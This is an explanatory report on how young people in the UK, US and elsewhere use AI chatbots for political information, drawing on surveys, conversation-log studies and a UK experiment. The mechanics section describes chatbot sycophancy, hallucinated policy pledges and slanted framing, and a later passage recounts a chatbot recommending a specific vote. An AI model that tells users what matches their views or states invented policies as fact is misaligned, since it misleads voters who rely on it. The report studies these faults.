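# Young people learning about politics from AI chatbots: benefits and risks

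## How young people learn about politics, and how a chatbot answers a political question

A chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that answers typed or spoken questions in ordinary language. Students and young voters now ask chatbots what a policy means, whether a claim is true, how the parties differ and sometimes whom to vote for. A chatbot will explain a housing policy at any hour, as simply as the user likes, to someone who would never open a manifesto. It may also get the policy wrong, and the people who would gain most from the explanation are probably the least able to spot the mistake, because they knew little to begin with. How much that matters depends on what other sources of information they have.

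### Where young people get political information

More young people in the UK come across politics on social media than in the classroom, according to a study of 2,501 people aged 11 to 25. The polling firm BMG Research carried it out for the Electoral Commission, which oversees British elections and published the results in March 2026 in *Young people trust political information at school*. Only 30% of the under-18s said they had learnt about politics at school. Most young people trusted what they learnt there, and 78% wanted more of it.

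The 30% figure depends on what pupils remember and what they count as politics. A pupil who had lessons on Parliament but forgot them, or didn't think of them as politics, would be among the other 70%. The 48% who said they see fake political information at least once a week is also a self-reported figure, and nobody checked whether the posts were fake.

Some of the shortfall seems to come from what teachers believe they are allowed to discuss. Some pupils told Shout Out UK (2026), an organisation that teaches political literacy, that their teachers were "forbidden to discuss political parties", although the Department for Education's guidance on impartiality specifically allows it. The number of pupils who reported this is not given. A pupil in such a class could learn how a bill becomes law without hearing what any party wants to do about rents.

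The research firm Public First ran four focus groups with pupils and found that place, family and experience had shaped their political identities more than formal teaching had. Many teenagers also come across politics online. In late 2025 the pollster Opinium surveyed 573 people aged 13 to 17 for the charities Internet Matters and Full Fact. *Preparing young people to vote in a complex, attention-driven information environment* reports that 78% had seen news or politics online, including 74% of those aged 13 and 14. Of the 449 who see such content, 53% felt confident that they could tell whether it was true, with a margin of error of nearly five percentage points. Opinium also showed the teenagers four real claims from the 2024 election campaign, and 41% answered "don't know" or "unsure" to at least one. The charities, which want more teaching of media literacy, see this as a weakness. That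 may be partly right, but "unsure" is also a sensible answer when there is no chance to look up the claim.

The best recent American figures cover an older group, aged 18 to 29. *Youth Are Likely to Vote in 2026* (Booth and Stetkiewicz, 2026) reports a survey of 5,549 people in this age range for CIRCLE, a research centre at Tufts University that studies young voters. Their most common source of political information was social media posts from campaigning and community organisations they followed (45%), then traditional articles and broadcasts (43%) and news organisations' own posts (40%). Nearly a third named conversations with family and friends. Only 9% named posts by celebrities and influencers, so the popular belief that young people get their politics from influencers looks wrong, at least by their own account.

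In the Electoral Commission's research, young people who would not vote in a future general election mainly said that they were not interested or did not know whom to vote for. The Welsh part of the research, reported by Nation.Cymru, suggests that many also lack basic knowledge about elections. Two months before the May election to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, only 14% of the 417 young people in the Welsh sample knew it was coming. Some were as young as 11, but 16- and 17-year-olds could vote in it. Just over half lacked confidence about voting, and a third said this was because they did not know how to vote.

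Researchers use the term *political knowledge* for what a person can correctly state about issues, parties, candidates or institutions, and they measure it with test questions. Most surveys instead ask how informed people feel. Someone can feel much better informed after a fluent explanation and still get the test question wrong.

### Turnout and the voting age

Young people vote less than older people, but estimates of the gap vary widely. In the British Election Study, a large academic survey cited in the Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Votes at 16* (2026), 65.4% of 18- to 24-year-olds said they had voted in 2024, compared with 88.6% of people aged 66 and over. The society acknowledges that people overstate their voting in surveys. *Pathways to Participation for Marginalised Young People* estimates turnout at under 40% for the same age group, and at 22% among 18- to 34-year-olds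 in the lowest social group. Election Analysis' *Youthquake for the progressive left* puts turnout at under half, but only among *registered* 18- to 24-year-olds. This is consistent with the under-40% estimate, because many young people are not registered. About 60% of 18- and 19-year-olds are on the register, compared with 96% of people aged 65 and over.

The decline is not recent. According to the University of Exeter, turnout among 18- to 24-year-olds was 63% in 1979, 67% in 1992 and 55% in 2019. In the United States, Booth and Stetkiewicz put turnout among under-30s at 47% in 2024. For the November 2026 midterms, CIRCLE (2026) initially published only young people's share of all votes, which fell to 11% from 12% in 2022. It warned that this could reflect high turnout among everyone else.

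Better information alone would not fix this. When the CIRCLE survey asked what would make young Americans take part more, 48% chose less corporate money in politics, while 27% of women and 21% of men chose more information about candidates. Chatbots might serve that sizeable minority.

The UK government's Representation of the People Bill would lower the voting age to 16 for all UK elections and let people register from 14, according to the policy paper *Votes at 16* (2026). Scotland and Wales already allow 16-year-olds to vote in devolved and local elections, so the change would matter most in England and Northern Ireland. The Commons held its final vote on the bill on 2 September 2026, according to the voting record at Ayes and Noes. The bill then went to the Lords, where it was still in committee as of 1 December, with sittings planned up to 16 December, according to UK Parliament's *Representation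 of the People Bill* (2026). UK Parliament's list of amendments includes proposals to keep the age at 18, to set it at 17, and to hold a referendum first.

If it passes, around 1.5 million more people will be able to vote, according to Edwards (2026), an education officer at the Electoral Commission. The government has also promised to make citizenship a compulsory subject in primary schools. That will come too late for the first of these voters, because anyone who turns 16 in 2029, when the next general election is likely, is already at secondary school. They will depend on whatever the revised secondary curriculum offers in time.

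Young people will probably look for political information themselves. The Electoral Reform Society, which campaigns for votes at 16, cites German research in which 16- and 17-year-olds who had the vote sought out more election information, talked more with family and friends, and made more use of *voting advice applications*. These are questionnaires, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, that match a user's views with the parties' positions. The young Germans felt better informed as a result, though this does not show that they knew more. A voting advice application compares a fixed list of positions using a fixed rule, so two people who give identical answers get identical results, which a chatbot does not guarantee.

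### One question, followed through a chatbot

Suppose a 17-year-old types: "What do the parties say about rents?"

A chatbot's answer depends mostly on training that took place months earlier. The chatbot uses a *language model*, a system that developers train on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, next fragment of a word). The developers' software then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model will probably continue "The Green Party wants rent" with "controls". It has picked up a fact about the Greens without storing any page that states it.

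A model is more reliable on subjects that people have written more about. Thousands of articles cover Labour's and the Conservatives' housing policies, but only a few may cover a small party's. The model is therefore more likely to leave the small party out, or to give a policy that only sounds like the party's.

A second round of training teaches the model to answer questions rather than just continue text. People, and increasingly other models, rate sample answers, and the developers adjust the model to give answers like those rated highly. They also write rules for it, such as how to handle contested political questions. Both the original text and this second round can produce *slant*, a lean towards one party or side that recurs across a chatbot's answers to many questions. The ratings can also produce *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with the views its user has shown, because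 raters tend to give higher scores to answers that agree with them. If our 17-year-old had written "My landlord is robbing us, what do the parties say about rents?", a sycophantic chatbot would have described rent controls more favourably.

The training text also stops at a cut-off date. If the text ends in March and a party drops its promise of rent controls the following October, the model's internal numbers still reflect the promise. The wording of the answer may not show that it is out of date.

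Most chatbots can search the web for information newer than their training data, but the software first has to determine whether to search. In many products the model makes that choice by predicting from the wording of the question whether a search is needed, though settings and subscription can also matter. A question such as "What did the parties announce about rents this week?" clearly needs a search. If a question doesn't mention recent events, it can look like general knowledge, and the chatbot may answer it from training alone.

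If a search does go ahead, the system fetches documents or web pages and the model bases its answer on them, which is called *retrieval*. The model first turns the question into search terms, which can leave out a lot. If it searches for "Labour Conservative rent policy", the results probably won't mention Plaid Cymru. It may also search for the wrong country, because rent law differs between England, Scotland and Wales and the student never said where they live. The search engine then ranks the results, and might put a landlords' association or a tenants' campaign above the parties' own sites, or a manifesto from 2024 above a speech from last week. Some publishers block chatbots from reading their pages. Because manifestos are long, the system usually passes on extracts, so the model might receive "we will cap rent rises" without the condition "in areas of high demand".

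The model then writes the answer one fragment at a time, using the question and the extracts. The extracts strongly influence the answer, but the model's training still affects it, and a single sentence can mix material from both. This is the stage at which *hallucination* occurs, meaning that the chatbot presents a false statement as fact. For example, it might describe a pledge to limit rent rises to 3% a year that no party ever made. The model produces false sentences in the same way as true ones, so they read just as smoothly. This stage also determines which party comes first, how many lines each gets, and whether a policy is described as "protecting tenants" or "interfering in the market". These differences can make an answer favour one side even when every statement in it is accurate.

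Omissions are harder to catch than hallucinations. A suspicious reader can look up the 3% cap, but if the answer covers three parties and leaves out a fourth, it contains no claim about the fourth party to check.

Links are the last part of the answer, and they help only readers who open them. A link should mean that the page was among the chatbot's source material, but the page may not support the sentence beside it. A chatbot that has not searched can also produce a web address that leads nowhere, by the same process that it invents a pledge.

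### What different kinds of study can show

Each of these faults requires a different kind of evidence. For example, a researcher might want to know whether asking chatbots about politics leaves 17-year-olds better or worse informed.

A survey with a good sample can estimate how many people in a whole population, including under-18s, say they ask chatbots about politics. But what people report may be inaccurate. In the British turnout figures above, 65% of young respondents said they had voted, while other estimates are below 40%. Some of that gap is misreporting, and some arises because people who answer political surveys are more interested in politics than people who don't. Chatbot use is also hard to measure this way because search engines now place machine-written answers above their results, and a user may not think of that as a chatbot. A single survey also can't separate cause from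 effect. In the CIRCLE data, 47% of those extremely likely to vote used traditional news, compared with 34% of those extremely unlikely to. Following the news may make people more likely to vote, or people who already plan to vote may be more likely to follow the news.

Conversation logs record what users typed and how the chatbot replied, so researchers don't have to rely on users' memories. They show the exact wording, the follow-up questions, and whether the user had already revealed a political side. But they usually contain little information about the user. Age is often missing or a guess, and the logs come from one company's product or from volunteers who agreed to share them. The logs also end when the user closes the window, so they don't show whether a student believed the answer or voted based on it. Even the share of conversations counted as political depends on how researchers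 define the term, such as whether they include a question about a rent increase.

The best way to test cause and effect is a *randomised experiment*, which assigns people to different tools by chance so that researchers can attribute later differences to the tool. If half the participants research rents with a chatbot and half with a search engine, and the chatbot group then scores higher on a knowledge test, the chatbot is the likeliest reason. The result applies only to that comparison. A chatbot that teaches people more than they would learn with no information at all may still teach them less than a good leaflet. Experiments also ask people to use a tool they might never have opened, often for a few minutes, and often test them straight afterwards. Many recruit adults of all ages from online panels, so it is a reasonable guess, but still a guess, that a 16-year-old who has never voted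 would gain as a 45-year-old did.

None of these reliably catches wrong answers, because users cannot report errors they did not notice. To find those errors, researchers use an *audit*, in which they put prepared questions to chatbots and grade the answers. They can cover many chatbots, languages and parties quickly, and can repeat a question to see how much the answer varies. The error rate they find depends on the questions they choose. A rate of 10% means that the chatbot got a tenth of those questions wrong, and if the researchers picked hard or misleading ones, students asking ordinary questions will meet fewer errors. An audit cannot show whether anyone would have believed the answers. Its results also go out of date quickly, because companies replace their models every few months, sometimes under the same product name, and the version that researchers graded may be gone before the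 results are published.

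## How many young people use chatbots for politics, and what they ask

McClain, Anderson and colleagues found in *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) that about one in five Americans aged 13 to 17 have used a chatbot to get news. They surveyed 1,458 teenagers between 25 September and 9 October 2025, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. The polling firm Ipsos reached them through parents on its standing panel, so the results represent teenagers who live with their parents.

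This figure is probably an inaccurate measure of political use, because it includes teenagers who only asked about football or a film star and leaves out many who learnt something political without thinking of it as news. Among the same teenagers, 57% had used a chatbot to search for information, 54% to get help with schoolwork, and 48% to research a topic for school. A pupil who asks a chatbot how the Senate works while writing a history essay is learning about politics, but would probably report it as schoolwork.

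Black teenagers were the most likely to have used chatbots for news (29%), ahead of Hispanic (20%) and White (15%) teenagers. The figures by household income cover schoolwork but not news use. The share of teenagers who do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help is 20% in households earning under $30,000 a year, 15% in those earning up to $75,000, and 7% in those earning more.

It is unknown how teenagers' use of chatbots for politics varies with family income, which matters for any claim that chatbots bring political information to people who lacked it. Parents earning $75,000 or more were more likely than poorer parents to say that their teenager used chatbots at all (54% against 42%), but parents' reports aren't very reliable. Overall, 51% of parents said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did.

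### Getting news from a chatbot

Adults under 30 are not clearly more likely than those aged 30 to 49 to use chatbots for news or to search for information, and use drops mainly from age 50. *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), by the Pew Research Center, which also ran the teenage survey, covers 5,119 American adults surveyed in February 2026. It found that 15% of people aged 18 to 29 get news from chatbots, compared with 17% of those aged 30 to 49, 13% of those aged 50 to 64 and 8% of those aged 65 and over. The shares who use chatbots to search for information were 54% among under-30s and 53% among those aged 30 to 49.

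The teenagers' figure for news is a little higher than the 15% for young adults, but the difference may come from the wording. Pew reported whether teenagers "have ever used" chatbots to get news and whether adults "ever use" them for news. Someone who tried it once and never went back would have to say yes to the first wording but could reasonably say no to the second.

Weekly use is a stricter measure. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter in the yearly Digital News Report from the University of Oxford's Reuters Institute, covers dozens of countries. Across them, 10% of people used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. The share was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, but use grew fastest among people aged 25 to 34, rising four percentage points. Only 1% of all respondents called chatbots their main source of news, so most people who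 use them for news rely more on other sources.

These users mostly already follow the news. Among people extremely interested in news, 19% used chatbots for it, compared with 7% of people who were not very interested. The chapter doesn't split these figures by age, so there could be a group of 18-year-olds who ignore the news but ask a chatbot about it, though it is probably small.

### Information about elections, and help with choosing

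Scotland already lets 16-year-olds vote, so surveys there offer rare data on the youngest voters. *From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) reports a Survation poll of Scots taken in the week before the May 2026 election. Overall, 71% said they never used chatbots for anything to do with the election, as did nearly 90% of people over 65. But 16% of those aged 16 to 24 and 25% of those aged 25 to 34 used them often or very often for information about the election. As in the Pew survey, the youngest group did not use them the most.

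Overall, 7% of people also used a chatbot to help them decide whom to vote for. The figure was 13% among 16- to 24-year-olds and 10% among 25- to 34-year-olds. Luxton and colleagues suggest that chatbots may therefore have a significant effect on vote choice in some groups. The figures are weak evidence for this, partly because the article gives no sample size. In a typical sample of a thousand Scots, roughly 120 would be aged 16 to 24, and 13% of them would be about 16 people.

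It is also unclear what "help" meant to the people who ticked the box, since it could include both comparing candidates and recommending one. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot told him that it shouldn't tell him how to vote, but offered to compare candidates against criteria he chose. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who asked Claude for strategic voting options to keep a Republican out of the mayoral run-off. Claude told her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate she was considering.

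A larger British survey, reported in *How AI is shaping elections* (Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen, 2026), found less of this. Of the 2,137 UK adults surveyed, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity, only 4.5% had used AI to help decide whom to vote for in an upcoming election, though 14.1% were open to doing so in future. Far more (20.3%) used chatbots to find political information in general. Men were slightly more likely to do so than women (22.6% against 18.3%), and Reform UK supporters were more likely to than Green supporters (23.9% against 14%).

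Yousefi and colleagues found no significant differences in this use between age groups, which conflicts with almost every other survey. The most likely explanation is their sample, in which 93.1% of people had used a chatbot before. Only 49% of American adults in the Pew survey use chatbots at all, and Britain surely doesn't differ from the United States by that much. A 70-year-old who has joined an online survey panel and already uses chatbots probably resembles a 25-year-old more than most 70-year-olds do. So the result may well hold for people who are comfortable online, but not for the country as a whole.

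Another British poll found a very similar overall figure. Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation* (2026) surveyed 2,005 UK adults between 30 April and 6 May 2026, just before the local and devolved elections. In the poll, commissioned by the think tank Demos, 20% said they had used an AI chatbot or AI search service to find information about those elections, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services* (2026). The poll excluded under-18s, including the 16- and 17-year-olds who could vote in Scotland and Wales.

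Political use of chatbots in Britain has probably grown since the general election of July 2024. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) surveyed 2,499 people and found that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in that election. Yousefi and colleagues think political use may have more than doubled, from a 2024 figure of 9%. The samples and questions differ too much to put a number on the growth.

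*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, from the newsletter caucusai (2026), reports a poll of 1,892 registered voters in the United States, run from 5 to 10 May. Change Research asked voters which sources from a list they were likely to use to learn about candidates in 2026. Of voters under 35, 21% said they were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot, compared with 8% of those over 65. Far more of the under-35s (69%) expected to use social media. Voters of colour were more likely than white voters to expect to use a chatbot (21% against 12%), which fits the pattern among the teenagers Pew surveyed.

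The poll also suggests that chatbots are less likely to reach undecided voters. Only 9% of people undecided about the congressional election expected to use one, compared with 15% of Democratic supporters and 17% of Republican supporters. Undecided voters were also less likely to expect to use any of the other listed sources, perhaps because they are less interested in politics.

Caucusai argues that even a small group of chatbot users could decide a close election. The same is true of any small group, so the argument matters only if chatbots move these voters toward one side more than the other. A poll about where people plan to look for information can't show whether they do.

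Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, a group of five universities asked 1,220 people how likely they were to ask ChatGPT or another AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues. AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) reports that 17.2% of those aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to, and another 18.6% said they might. Only 8.4% of 35- to 54-year-olds and 5.9% of older people said they were likely to.

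AlgoSoc converts the overall figure of one in ten into 1.8 million citizens, which is too high because it is a tenth of the whole Dutch population, including small children. The number who wanted a voting recommendation must be lower still, because "advice on election issues" covers requests to explain the pension system as well as requests to name a party.

None of these American or Dutch figures covers what people had done by polling day. The Change Research poll was conducted six months before the November 2026 midterms, too early for many people to have thought about their local candidates. By October, NPR had found voters using chatbots to learn about races that newspapers barely cover, make tables comparing candidates for governor, and check viral claims. Such interviews are good evidence that people use chatbots in these ways, but they can't show how common each use is or whether it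 is more common among young people.

### Why the estimates differ

The table sets the main figures side by side, with the question that produced each one.

| Source | People surveyed | What the figure counts | Young people | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | US, aged 13–17, autumn 2025 | Have ever used a chatbot to get news | About 20% | – |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | Ever use a chatbot to get news | 15% (18–29) | 13% |
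| Reuters Institute | Adults in dozens of countries, 2026 | Use a chatbot for news weekly | 17% (youngest group) | 10% |
| Luxton and colleagues | Scotland, aged 16 and over, May 2026 | Used a chatbot to help decide a vote | 13% (16–24) | 7% |
| caucusai | US registered voters, May 2026 | Likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 21% (under 35) | 15% |
| AlgoSoc | Dutch adults, 2025 | Likely to ask AI for election advice | 17% (18–34) | 10% |
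| Yousefi and colleagues | UK adults, 2026 | Use chatbots to find political information | No significant age difference | 20% |

The figures differ partly because the questions cover different periods. Within one population, the share who have ever used a chatbot for news must be at least as high as the share who use one weekly. Yet the Reuters Institute's weekly figure for the youngest group (17%) is higher than Pew's "ever use" figure for Americans under 30 (15%), which the difference in periods can't explain. A likely reason is that the surveys cover different countries, since the Reuters Institute found most of the recent growth in parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and in Southern and Eastern Europe. Neither figure is a good estimate for young people in Britain.

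People's plans to use chatbots may not match what they later do. Someone who says in May that they are "somewhat likely" to look up candidates with a chatbot may forget, or may not vote. Others who had no such plan will ask one the night before the election. It isn't clear which group is bigger.

The wording of a question can matter even more than its time frame. In March 2026, a month after Pew's survey, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 American adults why they turned to chatbots for information about politics. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports that 56% chose the answer saying they never did. The other 44% gave some political use, more than three times the 13% of adults who told Pew that they get news from chatbots.

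The wording of the questions explains the gap better than a change in American habits over one month. Verasight worded its question as if everyone used chatbots for politics and offered a list of reasons, such as checking something they saw online (24%) or learning about a current issue (23%). Someone who once asked ChatGPT whether a meme was true could choose one of these, but would probably say no when Pew asked whether they "get news" from chatbots. Verasight's wording may also lead people who almost never use chatbots for politics to say that they do. Its published age figures cover only people aged 30 to 49 and 65 and over, so the survey adds nothing about young people.

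The same effect may explain a gap in the British data. Yousefi and colleagues report that 35.8% had used AI to fact-check political information, but only 20.3% named chatbots as a source of it. People who use a chatbot to check a claim from social media probably think of social media as the source.

Percentages can also mislead when someone changes the group they refer to. NPR reported that about half of American adults use chatbots and that about 42% *of users* search for information with them. The original Pew Research Center survey (2026) found that about four in ten of *all adults* do this, which is most chatbot users. Readers of the NPR version would think that only a minority of users search for information with chatbots.

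Many young people also read AI-written summaries in search results. Of Americans under 30, 72% told Pew that they read these, nearly five times as many as get news from chatbots. In the Change Research poll, 62% of voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, and many of them will have seen a summary without asking for it. In the survey by Yousefi and colleagues, slightly more people got political information from Google's AI summaries (24.6%) than from chatbots (20.3%).

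It is unclear how often political searches produce an AI summary. The Reuters Institute notes that Google omits these summaries for some news queries, particularly about breaking stories, but still shows them for background searches. People who ask "what is proportional representation?" would therefore see them more often than people who ask who won last night's debate. Young people who are starting to learn about politics ask a lot of background questions, so surveys that cover only chatbots probably miss a good part of their contact with AI-written political answers.

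A fair guess is that between an eighth and a quarter of young adults in these countries deliberately used chatbots for news or election information in 2025 and 2026. The share depends on how often someone had to do this to be counted. Fewer wanted help choosing a party. There is too little evidence to guess the share for under-18s outside the United States.

### Trust, and whether users check the sources

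Young people do not especially trust what chatbots tell them about politics. In the Scottish survey, 48% of 16- to 24-year-olds and 47% of 25- to 34-year-olds agreed that AI is biased, compared with 40% of all respondents. Only 13% of all respondents considered its political information completely or very accurate. In the Demos poll of UK adults, 49% did not trust chatbots for election information, the same share as for social media.

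In Luxton and colleagues' figures, young people use chatbots more than other age groups do and also distrust them more. They conclude that the heaviest users are the most sceptical, and suggest that people learn the limits of these systems by using them. But the figures compare age groups, not users with non-users, so the young people who distrust chatbots could easily be the ones who don't use them.

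The Reuters Institute found that 44% of people who use chatbots trusted news from them, compared with 17% of people who don't. People who trusted chatbots were also several times more likely to use them for news, a much stronger link than the one for social media. The Institute attributes this difference to people coming across news on social media by accident, whereas they have to decide to ask a chatbot. The results suggest that young people who ask chatbots about politics trust them more than the average person their age does, though they don't show whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust.

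Caucusai similarly claims that American voters' trust in AI rises with use. The evidence that trust varies with age is weak. In the Change Research poll, 31% of voters under 35 said that information from AI tools was at least as accurate as information from candidates, compared with 28% of all voters. Being as accurate as candidates is also a low standard, since 36% of voters said neither source was accurate. Another 36% said candidates were more accurate.

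People seem to trust chatbots more for some political tasks than for others. In the survey by Yousefi and colleagues, most people judged the political information they got from AI to be politically neutral and mostly or completely accurate. They trusted AI least for help with voting decisions. Similarly, Verasight found that 63% of adults in the United States were not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate in the midterms, though nearly half of those aged 30 to 49 were comfortable with it.

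Readers can catch some of a chatbot's mistakes by opening its links. In the 27 countries where the Reuters Institute asked about this, 4% of people said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. These percentages are shares of everyone, including people who never use a chatbot for news. Only 9% of people in these countries use one for news, so somewhere around four in ten of those users say they always or often click through.

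The true figure is probably lower than four in ten, because people were reporting their own behaviour and saying they check sources makes them look good. Among people who click through, chatbot users were less likely than search users to want more detail (51% against 59%) and more likely to want to verify the news or find out about the source. This means some users do treat the answer as something to check. These figures aren't broken down by age, and Reuters Institute respondents who use chatbots for news are unusually keen on news, so a 16-year-old doing homework may well check less.

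### What people ask for

People say they mostly ask chatbots to explain and check things. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 42% of those who use chatbots for news asked follow-up questions, 35% got the latest news, 34% asked for summaries, 33% asked whether a source was reliable and 30% asked for a story in simpler terms. In Britain, summaries were the most common use. Yousefi and colleagues found that fact-checking was the most common use, followed by looking into a particular political issue (33.5%). Finding out about a politician (17.1%) or about elections and how they work (12.8%) was less common.

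About a fifth of the people who had asked about a politician said the answer had changed their view of that person, with 10.1% becoming less favourable and 9.6% more favourable. These self-reports are weak evidence of how strongly chatbots persuade, because people are poor judges of what has influenced them.

Records of real conversations are a useful check on these accounts. The largest study of them, *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026), analysed 4.3 million conversations from 2023 to 2025, taken from three public collections. About three quarters come from WildChat, which gave people access to ChatGPT if they agreed to have their conversations published. Most of the rest come from a website where people compare language models, and a small share come from links that users had made public.

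Zu defined politics broadly, as anything that involves real public power or the work of governing. This covers wars, courts and taxes, but also a request for help with a complaint to a public agency. Zu had two language models label millions of messages and compared the labels with human coding of 3,000 messages. The main model and the human coding agreed 85% of the time on whether a message was political. The model tended to label too many messages as political, and people agreed with 77% of the labels it gave in that category.

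Only 3.9% of conversations contained anything political. These conversations included 248,935 political messages from users. In 64.7% of those messages, users asked for information or an explanation. They asked for help with writing in 13.0%, asked the chatbot to summarise, translate or otherwise process a document in 11.8%, and expressed an opinion or argued in 9.4%. The exact percentages are uncertain, because the model's labels for a message's purpose matched the human coding only 64% of the time. The overall pattern is much more reliable, since opinion and argument rose only to 11.6% even when Zu excluded government services, document work and legal help.

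Elections made up only 4.8% of political conversations in WildChat, while policy and legislation made up 18.7% and government services about the same. Since just 3.3% of all WildChat conversations were political, roughly one in 600 was about elections or voting.

This can be true even though surveys find that a tenth or more of young people turn to chatbots for help with a vote, because the surveys count people and the records count conversations. A student might use a chatbot 500 times a year for essays, recipes and job applications, and once to compare candidates. A survey would count that student as someone who used a chatbot for politics, though only about one in 500 of their conversations was political. WildChat also ends in July 2025, before much of the growth that the surveys describe, and it covers countries around the world, most of which were not holding an election at any given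 time.

Politics came up more often in longer conversations. In WildChat, it appeared in 2.6% of conversations with one user message and 12.4% of those with eleven or more. Some of this difference arises because longer conversations have more chances to touch on politics. Zu also argues that people tend to work through political questions over several messages. Johnson spent an evening working through his ballot this way.

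The records also show how often users reveal their political views, which matters for sycophancy because a chatbot can agree with a user's views only if it has some sign of what they are. In WildChat, 8.2% of political conversations contained an explicit opinion from the user, although wording can hint at one. Among conversations that people chose to make public, the share was 27.8%, presumably because people publish the ones in which they have something to say. After the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, American users became more likely to state opinions, and to state them in more extreme and emotional terms. Conversations outside the United States showed no comparable change.

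The records don't include users' ages. WildChat stores the time of each conversation and a rough location based on the user's internet address, and the model-comparison site's data don't include even a location. Young people use chatbots heavily, so many of these messages probably came from them, but nobody can tell which ones. The finding that 64.7% of political messages seek information therefore can't be applied to young people specifically. If many of the messages about government services came from adults dealing with taxes or benefits, the share among young people could be higher or lower.

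### How people word a political question

A German study avoids part of this problem by collecting messages inside a survey, where the researchers could also ask people their age. *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (2026), published by North Rhine-Westphalia's media regulator, Medienanstalt NRW, covers 2,009 people aged 16 and over who used chatbots at least occasionally. Between 24 March and 1 April 2026, participants typed questions into a working chatbot built into the questionnaire. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025.

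Each person did this twice. First they asked about any political topic that interested them. Then they chose up to three topics from a list and rated how much they knew about each, and the software gave them a headline on the one they knew least about. The second task resembles the situation of a new voter who is interested in an issue but knows little about it, although most participants were not new voters, as their average age was 48.

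Most people began with a single complete question. On the topic they chose, 59% did this, while 27% typed only keywords, such as "Iran war". On the unfamiliar topic, complete questions rose to 69% and keywords fell to 9%. One likely reason is that the headline gave people something specific to ask about. Very few people wrote several sentences with background or instructions. One who did asked about Trump's motives for war with Iran and wanted a structured, unbiased answer in no more than five sentences.

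Keyword searches were equally common in all age groups, so there is no sign here that people who grew up with the technology have dropped search-engine habits, at least when they ask about politics. A keyword search such as "Iran war" doesn't specify whether the user wants this morning's news, the history of the conflict or the arguments for and against it, so the chatbot has to infer this.

Most opening messages were neutral. When people chose their own topic, 69% of these messages were neutral and 25% were negative. Medienanstalt NRW attributes the negative ones to the subject matter, since many people asked about war. Some messages expressed a view or a worry. One person wrote that a ban on online anonymity was bad. Another asked how likely the far-right AfD was to win in the state of Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania, explaining that they wanted to move there and were concerned. A sycophantic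 chatbot could agree with the view or worry in these messages, even though neither person asked it to take a side.

Nearly a third of participants asked nothing further about the unfamiliar topic after the first answer. Medienanstalt NRW suspects that they lacked interest in it, which is plausible because they were working through a questionnaire. In conversations about participants' own topics, questions had fallen to 49% of messages by the third follow-up, and 29% were statements, including remarks such as "yes" or "thanks". If young people behave the same way outside a survey, what they learn depends mostly on their first question, and anything the first answer leaves out may never come up.

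The wording of that first question also affects whether the chatbot looks for current information. The researchers scored each message on how much it concerned current events and how checkable its answer was, then used these scores to predict when the chatbot would search the web. Both features were central to how it responded. For example, "How are things in Iran?" is plainly about current events, "What is international law?" is not, and "What do the parties say about rents?" falls somewhere in between.

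## Experiments comparing chatbots with web search for political learning

British adults who researched political issues with a chatbot learnt about as much as those who used a search engine. This is the main result of *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, by Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI.

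The same paper contains the survey behind the estimate that 13% of eligible voters used a chatbot for political information around the 2024 general election. The survey took place in the four days after the vote and covered the previous four weeks. The 13% figure is based on people who ticked "UK current affairs or political issues", which included the election but also subjects such as the war in Ukraine. The wording mattered here too, as only 9% named chatbots when asked where they had found out about UK politics.

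Of those who used chatbots for politics, 87% thought the replies were accurate and 89% found them useful. These ratings are weak evidence of whether anyone learnt anything true, and the researchers ran their trials to test this.

### How the British trial measured learning

The trial comparing chatbots with search recruited 1,147 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant used a seven-point scale to rate how far they agreed with 16 statements, eight true and eight false. The statements covered climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. One true statement was that the UK's ten warmest years on record have all come since 2002. One false statement was that the prison population had tripled in ten years and now exceeded 100,000.

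Participants then researched two of the four topics, which the software picked at random. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral) and the others used a search engine. Afterwards they rated the statements on all four topics again.

Suppose someone researches immigration, and their average agreement rises from 4.5 to 5 for true statements and falls from 4 to 3.5 for false ones. The gap between the two averages has widened by one point. But people may also change their ratings just because they have seen the statements before. If the gap widens by 0.2 points on the topics this person did not research, the gain from the research is the other 0.8. A person who became more inclined to agree with everything would show no gain. The trial compared this gain between the chatbot and search groups.

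The researchers estimated that doing research widened the gap by 0.26 on average, and by 0.02 more with a chatbot than with a search engine. The result was similar for all three families of chatbot. These figures are in the units of a statistical model, not points on the seven-point scale. Chatbot users spent 17.9 minutes on their two topics, slightly less than the 19.8 minutes search users spent.

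Doing research with a chatbot or web search also made people a little more likely to agree with progressive opinions, such as that prisons should rehabilitate offenders. The shift was about the same with either tool, so it doesn't seem to come from anything particular to chatbots.

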